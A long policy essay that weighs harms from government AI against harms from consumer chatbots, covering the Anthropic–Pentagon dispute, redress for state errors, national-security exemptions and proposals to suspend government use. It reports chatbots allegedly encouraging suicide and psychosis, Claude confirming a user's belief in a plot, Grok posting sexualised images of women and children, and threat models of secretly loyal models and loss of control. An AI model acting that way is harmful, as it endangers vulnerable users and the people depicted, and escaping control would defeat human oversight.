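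The supplier's principle is that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they think unsafe or wrong. Developers often know better than the buyer where a model fails, and Amodei argued against some weapons uses largely because he thought Claude was not reliable enough. Once software has replaced the analysts, engineers are also among the few people left who can object on grounds of conscience. A limit that a company states before the buyer signs is not a veto over military operations, because the buyer can use another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The principle has wide support, including briefs from 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, the ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

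The two principles are usually compatible, because the government can choose what to buy and the company can choose what to sell. They conflict if the company keeps control of the product after the sale, or if the government punishes a refusal with more than the loss of the contract. The evidence suggests that the government was mainly responsible for the conflict in this dispute, because it tried to cut Anthropic off from a large part of its private business, while Anthropic had no technical control over the Claude models the Pentagon was using. The Pentagon then accepted OpenAI as a supplier, which, by its own account of its cloud arrangement, had more practical control than Anthropic did.

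### What a usage policy can achieve

A soldier who refuses an order knows what the order was, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and no technical way to enforce its policy. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on American protesters, the company would have found out only if an insider had told it.

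A usage policy is also weak because the state needs only one willing supplier. An operation that depends on 2,000 people can fail if a few of them refuse, but suppliers can block a use only if all of them refuse. Suppose five companies make a good enough model and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the state has a 41% chance of finding a supplier. If each company has a 50% chance of refusing, the state's chance rises to 97%.

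So far, when one company has withdrawn or refused, others have taken its place. Google let its contract for Maven lapse after staff protests in 2018, and other companies took over the work. OpenAI's offer replaced Anthropic's within hours. A government could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, without any supplier's agreement.

A refusal can still cause delay and publicity. According to Abiri, the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after Trump's order because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove at once. The public also learned from the dispute that the Pentagon wanted a contract without these limits, and OpenAI added its surveillance clause only after the dispute became public. Anthropic's refusal may well have helped produce that clause, though nobody can prove it.

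The next company that considers refusing will also look at what refusing cost Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands. If suppliers believe that, each becomes less likely to refuse, and the chance that all of them refuse falls much faster.

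To guard against coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can use a secretly loyal model to take control of the armed forces. That is sensible advice, but it also makes it easier for a government to ignore a supplier that objects.

Abiri concludes that only public institutions can restrain the state, and that this restraint should not depend on one chief executive's courage. Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, so that they applied to every supplier and to any model the government built itself. Someone outside the agency would still have to detect violations by officials.

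## Why errors by the state are hard to correct

In November 2004 an FBI agent in California filled in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The agent misread the instructions and ticked the boxes the wrong way round, which put her on the no-fly list. Two months later police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her as she tried to board a flight. They let her fly to Malaysia the next day, and the United States then revoked her visa. The agent noticed the mistake in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

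No AI was involved, but people whom software wrongly flags have to get through the same five steps to correct the error:

1. They learn that AI, or a database, was behind the decision.
2. They see the evidence.
3. They reach a court or another reviewer with the power to act.
4. They get a remedy, such as release, a clean record or money.
5. The agency changes the system so that it does not repeat the error.

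If half the people who reached each step got through it, only about 3% (0.5⁵) of those affected would complete all five. A reform that guaranteed success at one step would raise that to about 6%.

### What blocks each step

The government refused to tell Ibrahim whether she was on the list, because its policy was to neither confirm nor deny that anyone was on it. Police have also left their use of facial recognition out of warrant applications. Even a legal duty to tell people may not be enough. Since 2008, US prosecutors have had to notify defendants when evidence comes from Section 702 surveillance, but the Justice Department notified nobody until late 2013.

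The EU AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that police instead follow an older directive. That directive lets countries delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation or national security.

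People who do find out may still not see the evidence, because the company or the state can keep it secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, although the sentencing judge had seen a risk score whose formula the software company treated as a trade secret. Courts can order disclosure, as a New Jersey appeals court did in 2023 when it told prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition software that had produced his name.

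The state's own secrecy is harder to overcome. Under the state-secrets privilege, the US government can withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, when widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The report became public about half a century later, and it described poor maintenance rather than secret equipment. When AI is involved, a decision can be hard to reconstruct even after declassification because, as Just Security points out, officers may receive a recommendation without understanding how the software produced it.

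To sue in an American court, a person must show a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared Section 702 surveillance lacked standing. They could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, and the government, which alone knew whether it had, was not required to tell them.

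Foreigners abroad have even less chance in court. A trial judge twice threw out claims by Ibrahim, and an appeals court twice revived them, partly because her years at Stanford had given her a strong connection to the United States, which a farmer in Yemen lacks. When relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 drone strike sued, the appeals court in Washington held in 2017 that judges could not review the decision to fire. That was not a ruling on standing, but it still prevented the family's claims from being heard. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the ruling, called congressional oversight of such strikes "a joke" in a separate opinion.

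A person who wins may still get no money, because American police officers are immune from damages unless they broke "clearly established" law, which usually means that an earlier case had similar facts. Few earlier cases involve new technology, although the Kentucky judge in the facial recognition suit did deny immunity. Suing the federal government itself is possible but slow. In 2017 an FBI team raided the wrong house in Atlanta after its leader relied on a personal GPS device. Lower courts dismissed the family's suit, and the Supreme Court did not revive it until 2025.

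The worst case is when the state mistakes someone's identity and keeps the mistake secret. At the end of 2003, Macedonian police detained Khaled El-Masri, a German whose name resembled that of an al-Qaeda suspect. The CIA then held him in Afghanistan for about four months. American courts dismissed his suit to protect state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, not the United States, to pay him €60,000.

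Ibrahim won in January 2014, more than nine years after the agent filled in the form. The judge ordered the government to remove the error from every linked database. Correcting only the original entry would have left the copies in place. Removing every copy would be harder today if a language model had already included the error in summaries that other agencies had saved.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection against sabotage, but it also means that a supplier who finds a dangerous fault needs approval before making a major fix. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would set up a repository of AI failures, which would help engineers. But Just Security found that none of the Senate bills on military AI requires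 an investigation after AI contributes to civilian deaths. Without that requirement, outsiders depend on the military's willingness to report on itself, as the unpublished Minab inquiry shows.

### What the national-security exemptions cover

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a contractor runs them. The exemption depends on how a system is used. Recital 24, which explains the exemption, confirms that a system sold to police falls outside the Act when it is used for national security. The Act therefore covers a face-search program when detectives use it to look for a burglar, but not when an intelligence service uses it to look for a spy. If a system serves both purposes, the word "exclusively" should keep it within the Act, but someone outside the agency would have to know about both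 uses to enforce this.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which rewrote other parts of Article 2 but kept the exemption. The regulation also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so lawmakers were willing to add prohibitions where the harm came mainly from consumer products. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, by sixteen months for uses such as policing and border control. The duties for those uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software.

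European courts keep some control over national-security measures. Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the EU's top court can review such a measure when it places duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A government can therefore be challenged if it orders phone companies to hand over records, but possibly not if it collects the data itself.

The 2024 treaty on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, contains the best statement of what correction requires. Article 14 calls for countries to give people enough information to contest a decision, a way to complain and an effective remedy. But countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect "national security interests", and it does not cover national defence at all. Exempt security work is still expected to respect human-rights law, a condition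 missing from Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act. Francesca Fanucci, a civil-society lawyer quoted by SecurityWeek, said the treaty's principles and obligations were so "fraught with caveats" that they raised serious questions about legal certainty and enforcement.

The treaty is also not yet in force, on the latest count. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates that ratification to 15 May 2026.

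US national security systems are exempt from the ordinary federal rules on high-impact AI. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden set separate rules for them, with a framework that banned some uses outright, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. The order on suppliers, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded the memorandum and its guidance. The order forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders accountable for civil liberties, but it leaves the detail to a new policy, due by 3 September, and a classified annex. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the order gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights in practice.

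Trump's memorandum refers to laws that protect the privacy of "American citizens" but makes no equivalent promise to foreigners. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The clause ruling out such rights is standard in presidential memoranda, including Biden's, so people harmed by a breach could not have sued under the old rules either. But they have lost a public list of forbidden uses to hold officials to.

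British intelligence agencies have a separate data-protection regime under Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, according to *Scope and key definitions* by the ICO, the data regulator. Part 4 gives people rights to see their data and to challenge fully automated decisions. An agency can set these rights aside where national security requires it, and a certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that it does. While Parliament was debating the bill, Privacy International (2017) objected that the certificates had no time limit and that people could not challenge them. The final Act lets a person "directly affected" appeal to a tribunal, but people can use this right only if they find out that they are affected.

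The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since expanded the regime. Its data-protection provisions, now in force, let ministers bring police forces under the intelligence agencies' rules when the two work together. In Statewatch's *UK undermining data protection rights and putting EU agreements at risk*, a group of civil-liberties organisations objected to the bill's broad exemptions for government and police and its weaker protection against automated decisions.

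### Two public failures that lasted for years

Two scandals show that false automated accusations can stand for a long time even at benefit offices. These offices are much less secret than intelligence agencies, so their errors should be quicker to correct.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple automation, not machine learning. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The formula treated them as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year, which made their honest benefit claims look false. The agency demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips years old.

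Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several of the debts unlawful. An appeal would have produced a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. The people in those cases had got through the first four steps, but their rulings did not help the hundreds of thousands of others. A federal court case ended the practice in November 2019.

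The Dutch scandal involved machine learning, although harsh rules and officials caused most of the harm. The tax office accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud over errors as small as a missing signature, and made many repay everything they had received. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, with nationality as one factor. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told the reason for the score. Parents who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, and later apologised.

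| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Time until the practice ended | More than four years (2015–2019) | Up to 14 years (about 2005–2019) |
| Money returned or promised | A$751 million in refunds, A$112 million in a 2021 settlement and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 per victim, or €1.2 billion for 40,000 |

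These cases are favourable in some ways. The victims got letters, so they knew the state had accused them, and most could vote. The harm was largely financial, so the state could repay at least part of it. Someone secretly flagged by an intelligence agency has none of these advantages. The public record also leaves out errors that nobody found, so two corrected scandals are weak evidence of how often the state corrects its errors.

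### Are companies easier to correct?

A company cannot classify its files or grant itself immunity, and people it harms can sue for damages. But its terms can require customers to use a private arbitrator instead of a court, and such clauses often stop them from suing as a group. A company may also be unable to pay damages. Clearview AI, a face-search company, could not afford to pay the people who sued over its use of their photographs. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave them a 23% stake in the company, so they now benefit financially if it succeeds.

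A government has no such excuse. Australia and the Netherlands could both pay, and Dutch politicians offered a flat sum so that parents would not have to prove each loss. Governments also answer to bodies such as auditors, ombudsmen and parliamentary inquiries, which have no real equivalent for companies, and citizens can request documents under information laws. These laws usually exempt sensitive security and police records, so they work worst for coercive functions.

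Elections are a limited check on these errors. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, but Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed on as prime minister. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, people whom the state has wrongly accused are a small minority, and foreigners cannot vote.

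The state's errors are therefore easier to correct than a company's when they openly harm many of its own citizens and money can repair the damage, but harder when the state acts in secret or abroad, or when someone is killed or jailed for months. Most coercive uses of AI involve secrecy, action abroad or harm of this kind, which supports the critics' claim.

But much of the difficulty comes from rules that a legislature or a court could change. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a Hamburg law that let police run automated analysis across their databases, and ordered the state of Hesse, which used Palantir's software, to rewrite a similar one. The people who brought the case had to show only that the law exposed them to a real risk, not that the software had flagged them. In *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court had held that such a risk was not enough.

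## How the harm compares with that of consumer chatbots

People have died after long conversations with chatbots, and some of their families blame the companies. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. In January 2026 Character.AI and its backer Google agreed to settle that case and several others. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), so anyone with an unsettled claim may struggle to collect damages.

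OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces a growing number of similar suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, filed three more against OpenAI in October. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. In the other two, users allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. A couple also allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for taking their daughter off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

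Even if juries accept all these allegations, the cases cannot show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so roughly 72,000 of those users would die by suicide each year if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the number of deaths would rise or fall by about 720 a year. No published study is large enough to detect an effect of that size.

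### Loneliness and dependence

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use reported lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person explained most of the difference. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original sample had dropped out. The researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start, but a survey cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led people both to chat more and to feel worse.

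Experiments can give better evidence if they randomise the factor being studied. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine versions of a daily ChatGPT task for four weeks. The versions differed in topic and in whether people typed or spoke. Participants who chatted for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is only a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

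The best causal evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Those who talked to a warmer version became more attached to it and more interested in future AI companionship, even though they found it less appealing over the four weeks.

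Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles early dependence. Warm models produced one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. Those figures compare warm models with cold ones, and personal conversations with political ones, so they don't measure how using AI compares with not using it. Using a warm model for a month had no measurable effect on mental health.

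Chatbots also have measured benefits. In experiments reviewed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube. In another experiment, daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting with an AI. In a six-week randomised trial at several institutions, described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with a well-being app reported more positive feelings than students without it. Gains at work are easier to measure. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang found that professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster and received higher grades for their work.

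More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them presumably find it useful. The person who takes the risk of using a chatbot is usually the one who benefits. Police AI may make the public safer, but it doesn't benefit the people it wrongly flags.

### Wrong advice and fraud

Chatbots often give wrong advice, and people often follow their advice. The British consumer group Which? asked each of six AI tools 40 everyday questions and found inaccurate and risky answers about money, law and health. In a UK AI Security Institute trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed a personal problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters later reported following its advice, which did not improve their well-being.

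It is much harder to say how many people this hurts. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) is weak evidence because it is a price-comparison website's headline. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study that used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. The four researchers, two of whom worked for Anthropic, usually could not see what people did next, so they could not measure how many were harmed. Users gave better ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, so a company that trains its models to please users may make the problem worse.

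AI-assisted fraud hurts people who never chose to use AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime that year, but the FBI did not say how much of it involved AI.

### Grok's sexual images

The largest documented case of consumer harm began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images posted by Grok in nine days. They had AI models sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised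 images of women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that three million images in the full set were sexual. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in the full set. Because 101 is a small number, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so it is unclear how many of the images were illegal.

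X restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the rules a week later, but Grok's own app and website kept making sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

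Neglect made this harm more likely. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok.

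The scandal weakens one of the critics' main arguments, that people can opt out of consumer AI but not of the state's, because the women and children in those photographs had never opted in. But outsiders could at least act against the company. Malaysia and Indonesia took Grok off the market, French authorities searched X's Paris offices, and British and EU regulators opened investigations. The EU's was still unfinished in December 2026, so these actions had not necessarily solved the problem.

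### A rough way to compare

These harms differ so much in kind that people tend to compare the worst case on one side with the typical case on the other. A simple formula makes the assumptions visible:

harm = uses × chance of serious error × chance it is acted on × severity × share left uncorrected

Severity here means days of freedom or normal life lost. The table compares a year's use of a modest chatbot with a year's use of a police face-search system, then repeats the comparison with one number changed.

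| Hypothetical system | Uses | Serious error | Acted on | Severity | Left uncorrected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100 million conversations | 0.076% | 75% | 1 day | 50% | 28,500 days |
| Arrest system | 100,000 searches | 1% | 1% | 100 days | 50% | 500 days |
| Chatbot with milder errors | 100 million conversations | 0.076% | 75% | 20 minutes | 50% | 396 days |

The chatbot's error rate is what Sharma and colleagues found for dangerous conversations, and the 75% comes from Luettgau and colleagues' trial. People are probably less likely to follow seriously bad advice, so 75% may be too high. The number of searches is close to the yearly total for FACES, Florida's face database. The other figures are guesses. The arrest row implies ten wrongful arrests a year, which is a lot for one database when only sixteen are known nationwide.

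In the first comparison, the chatbot does 57 times as much harm as the arrest system. But the arrest system does more harm if the average bad answer loses someone 20 minutes instead of a day. Nobody has measured that average, and both values are plausible. The arrest system also does more harm if the police run 10 million searches instead of 100,000, which would bring its total to 50,000 days. Phones that let officers scan faces in the street make such growth easy to imagine.

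The harm per use depends less on these guesses. On average, somebody loses about seven minutes of freedom per search and about 25 seconds per conversation, even if each error in a conversation is assumed to take a full day. Once someone acts on an error, the difference grows to a hundredfold.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only harm caused by errors, so it misses harm from a system that does exactly what its operator wants, which is most of what opponents of state surveillance object to. For example, if a government uses a model to list its critics and the list is perfectly accurate, the chance of error is zero and so is the calculated harm.

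The harm from deliberate abuse has to be estimated separately. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government uses its files to detain a million critics for 100 days each. The expected harm is a million days a year, 35 times the chatbot's total in the first row. This result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which is a guess about politics that testing the software cannot improve. That figure would be far too high for some countries and too low for others.

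Abuse matters with consumer chatbots too. Grok made the images because users asked for them and the company allowed it, so they would barely show up in a count of errors either. But a government could prosecute the users who committed that abuse, whereas when the government is the abuser, someone has to find a prosecutor willing to act against it.

### A billion small harms

The most obvious objection to the critics is that small harms can add up. About 4% of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support. The same share nationwide would be around 2.2 million people. If one in 11 of them came to want the AI more but like it less, there would be 200,000 cases in Britain alone. The trial compared two kinds of chatbot over a month, so it does not strictly support this extrapolation, but the estimate gives a sense of the possible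 scale.

A defender of the claim can object that the formula treats 100 people who each lose a day as equal to one innocent person who spends 100 days in jail. Many people would say the jail term is much worse, because the prisoner can lose their job, home or children, and because the state inflicts it on purpose. That is a reasonable moral view, but it is not enough to dismiss consumer harm, because some of the alleged harms are deaths rather than small losses spread across many people. If chatbots did raise their users' suicide risk by 1%, they would cause more deaths each year than the Minab school strike did.

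### Criminals, and AI that nobody controls

Criminals can use public models too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts, such as designing a pathogen or attacking power grids. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it failed in its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin. A model able to correct the cult's mistakes might have made those attacks deadly.

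An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than wrongful arrests or bad advice will. A model that students use for homework may also help a terrorist make a biological weapon, and rules for the police will not prevent that. Critics of state AI could correctly answer that the victims would not be consumers, or that governments have built biological weapons themselves, but neither point makes a widely available model safe.

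Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop it. This risk is not specific to government or consumer use, because it could begin on a developer's own computers before anyone buys the model. Government use could make the outcome worse, for instance if the system already had access to weapons. Still, someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger has good reason to find the comparison between police use and chatbots irrelevant.

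### The same models in both markets

Another objection is that government AI and consumer AI are often the same product. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes a pilot of Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that began before the Energy Department finished its risk assessment. Shortly after the image scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. Branch works for Public Citizen, which had already asked the government to drop Grok.

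When governments and consumers use the same model, a consumer scandal can be a sign of problems in government use, though sharing a model doesn't make the two uses equally dangerous. The company that let Grok digitally undress children in publicly posted images may have been no more careful with the version it sold to the Pentagon, and outsiders can't test that version.

Data from consumer chatbots can also reach the government. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a ChatGPT user in a child-abuse investigation, the first known case of its kind, according to Forbes. OpenAI has said that it may also refer users who threaten others to the police. These practices are defensible, but they mean that a private conversation can become police evidence. Kirk and colleagues found that people were comfortable sharing personal information with every version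 of the study's chatbot, and slightly more comfortable when it was warm.

Agencies might not always need a warrant to get people's chatbot conversations, since federal agencies already buy other personal data from brokers. In November 2026, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected when Character.AI's bankruptcy put users' chats up for sale. A buyer won the platform at auction in December, subject to court approval. Character.AI says that user data will move with the service, except for the data of under-18s. There is no sign that any agency wants the chats.

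### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that government AI does more harm per error is convincing. A chatbot's worst error can be as bad as the state's, since either can lead to a death, but its typical error is a wrong fact that someone ignores or a bad idea that wastes their afternoon. When the state acts on a typical error in a coercive function, someone may be stopped, jailed, deported or shot at, and secrecy often makes the error harder to correct.

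There is no good evidence that state AI does more total harm today. Chatbots have so many more users that they could easily do more, and three million sexual images in under two weeks is a larger documented count of harm than anyone has shown for police software. But nobody knows the net effect of chatbots on their users, and much of what armies and intelligence agencies do with AI is secret, so it would be a mistake to say confidently which does more harm.

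In the worst case, a government could use AI to make itself impossible to remove, which would be far worse than anything a companion app is likely to do. Grey and Segerie put permanent totalitarian rule and loss of control over AI in the same category as human extinction, and an engineered pandemic could come close. So the worst case for government use is worse than that for ordinary chatbot use, but not worse than that for everything chatbot companies might release. Suspending the government's own use of AI would do little about a pandemic that began with a public model.

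## Proposals to suspend government use

Suspension is the only one of the three policy options that acts directly on the state. A workable suspension must specify which systems stop, what triggers the stop and what ends it. Without a way to end, it is in effect a ban, but it may change very little if the agency can lift it at will.

### Stopping everything, or one kind of use

The broadest proposal comes from Public Citizen and its allies, who sent OMB three letters about Grok. In the first, dated 28 August 2025, the coalition also opposed any federal use of language models until Congress passes robust legislation. That would stop a park ranger from drafting a press release with a chatbot, but not immigration officers from scanning faces in the street with Mobile Fortify, which is not a language model. The coalition didn't define "robust", so it is unclear when the suspension should end.

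Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, wanted to stop particular uses instead. In September 2021 she called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, until adequate safeguards exist. Her office was more specific about facial recognition in public places, saying authorities should first have to show that it complies with privacy law, has no significant accuracy problems and does not discriminate. London's police could probably meet the accuracy condition with their current settings, but their system has produced too few false alerts to show whether it discriminates.

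A suspension that depends on an international agreement can last many years. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked countries to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework for these weapons. They still have not agreed on one, so any suspension begun on those terms would still be in force.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because the talks work by consensus, either country could block the result. The decision does not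 stop any army from building or using these weapons in the meantime.

In June 2026, a civil-society coalition called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand, made in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, also covered software that only recommends targets. The coalition argued that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm, so it set no condition for resuming supply.

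Crews's proposals also restrict government use of AI without a plan for resuming it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that employs him, announced his model legislation in *Model Legislation On Artificial Intelligence To Regulate Government, Not Big Tech* (2024). It would regulate government use of AI but not companies. His proposed ban on AI in warrantless sweeps has no end date either, but it would not apply to an agency with a warrant, so a judge could in effect lift it case by case. Few of the other proposals give the decision to someone so independent of the agency.

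### Stopping one product

The second letter on Grok followed a contract that offered the model to every federal agency for 42 cents each until March 2027. In Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI*, dated 29 October 2025, the coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok until the office had fully assessed whether the model complied with the government's AI rules. One of those rules, an executive order, requires models to be "truth-seeking". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Grok's antisemitic answers "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate" when a senator confronted him with examples.

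The coalition wrote again after Grok produced sexual images of women and children. Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* also asked for the results of Grok's safety tests and an investigation into how it was approved.

These terms are precise enough for agencies to follow, but the administration that bought Grok would also decide whether it passed. OMB had not ordered a stop by the third letter, and by June 2026 the Pentagon had said Grok was contributing to Maven. Even if OMB had ordered a stop, it might not have covered that use, because the rules the coalition relied on exempt national security systems.

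The biggest product suspension of 2026, Trump's order against Anthropic, was not prompted by a failed test. A power to suspend individual products can therefore strengthen the state by letting officials punish a supplier that resists them. This power would be harder to abuse if officials had to publish their evidence and apply the same test to every supplier.

### Stopping after a disaster

In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes a rule for AI-assisted targeting under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions. An independent reviewer would then examine the data and the approval process, and the military would have to explain the system's role in public. The rule is similar to the "error budget" that software engineers sometimes use. When a service fails more often than they have agreed to tolerate,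 they stop releasing new versions until they have fixed the cause.

Suspending Maven over Minab would have been a drastic measure. The press reported the first official finding of likely American responsibility on 6 March 2026, a month before the campaign ended. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, so a suspension would have forced planners back to much slower methods. If the suspension had lasted until the Pentagon published its findings, it would still have been in force in late November.

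Commanders would therefore have a strong motive to deny that the harm was grave or that the software had contributed. Hudson does not settle who would judge the evidence. An inspector with direct access to Maven's records would be a better judge than the command that ordered the strike. But the rule would also give the Pentagon a reason to finish its investigation quickly, which it lacked after Minab.

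### Off until tested

The United States already requires civilian agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that do not meet minimum safeguards. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025, set this requirement and gave agencies a year to put the safeguards in place for every high-impact use of AI.

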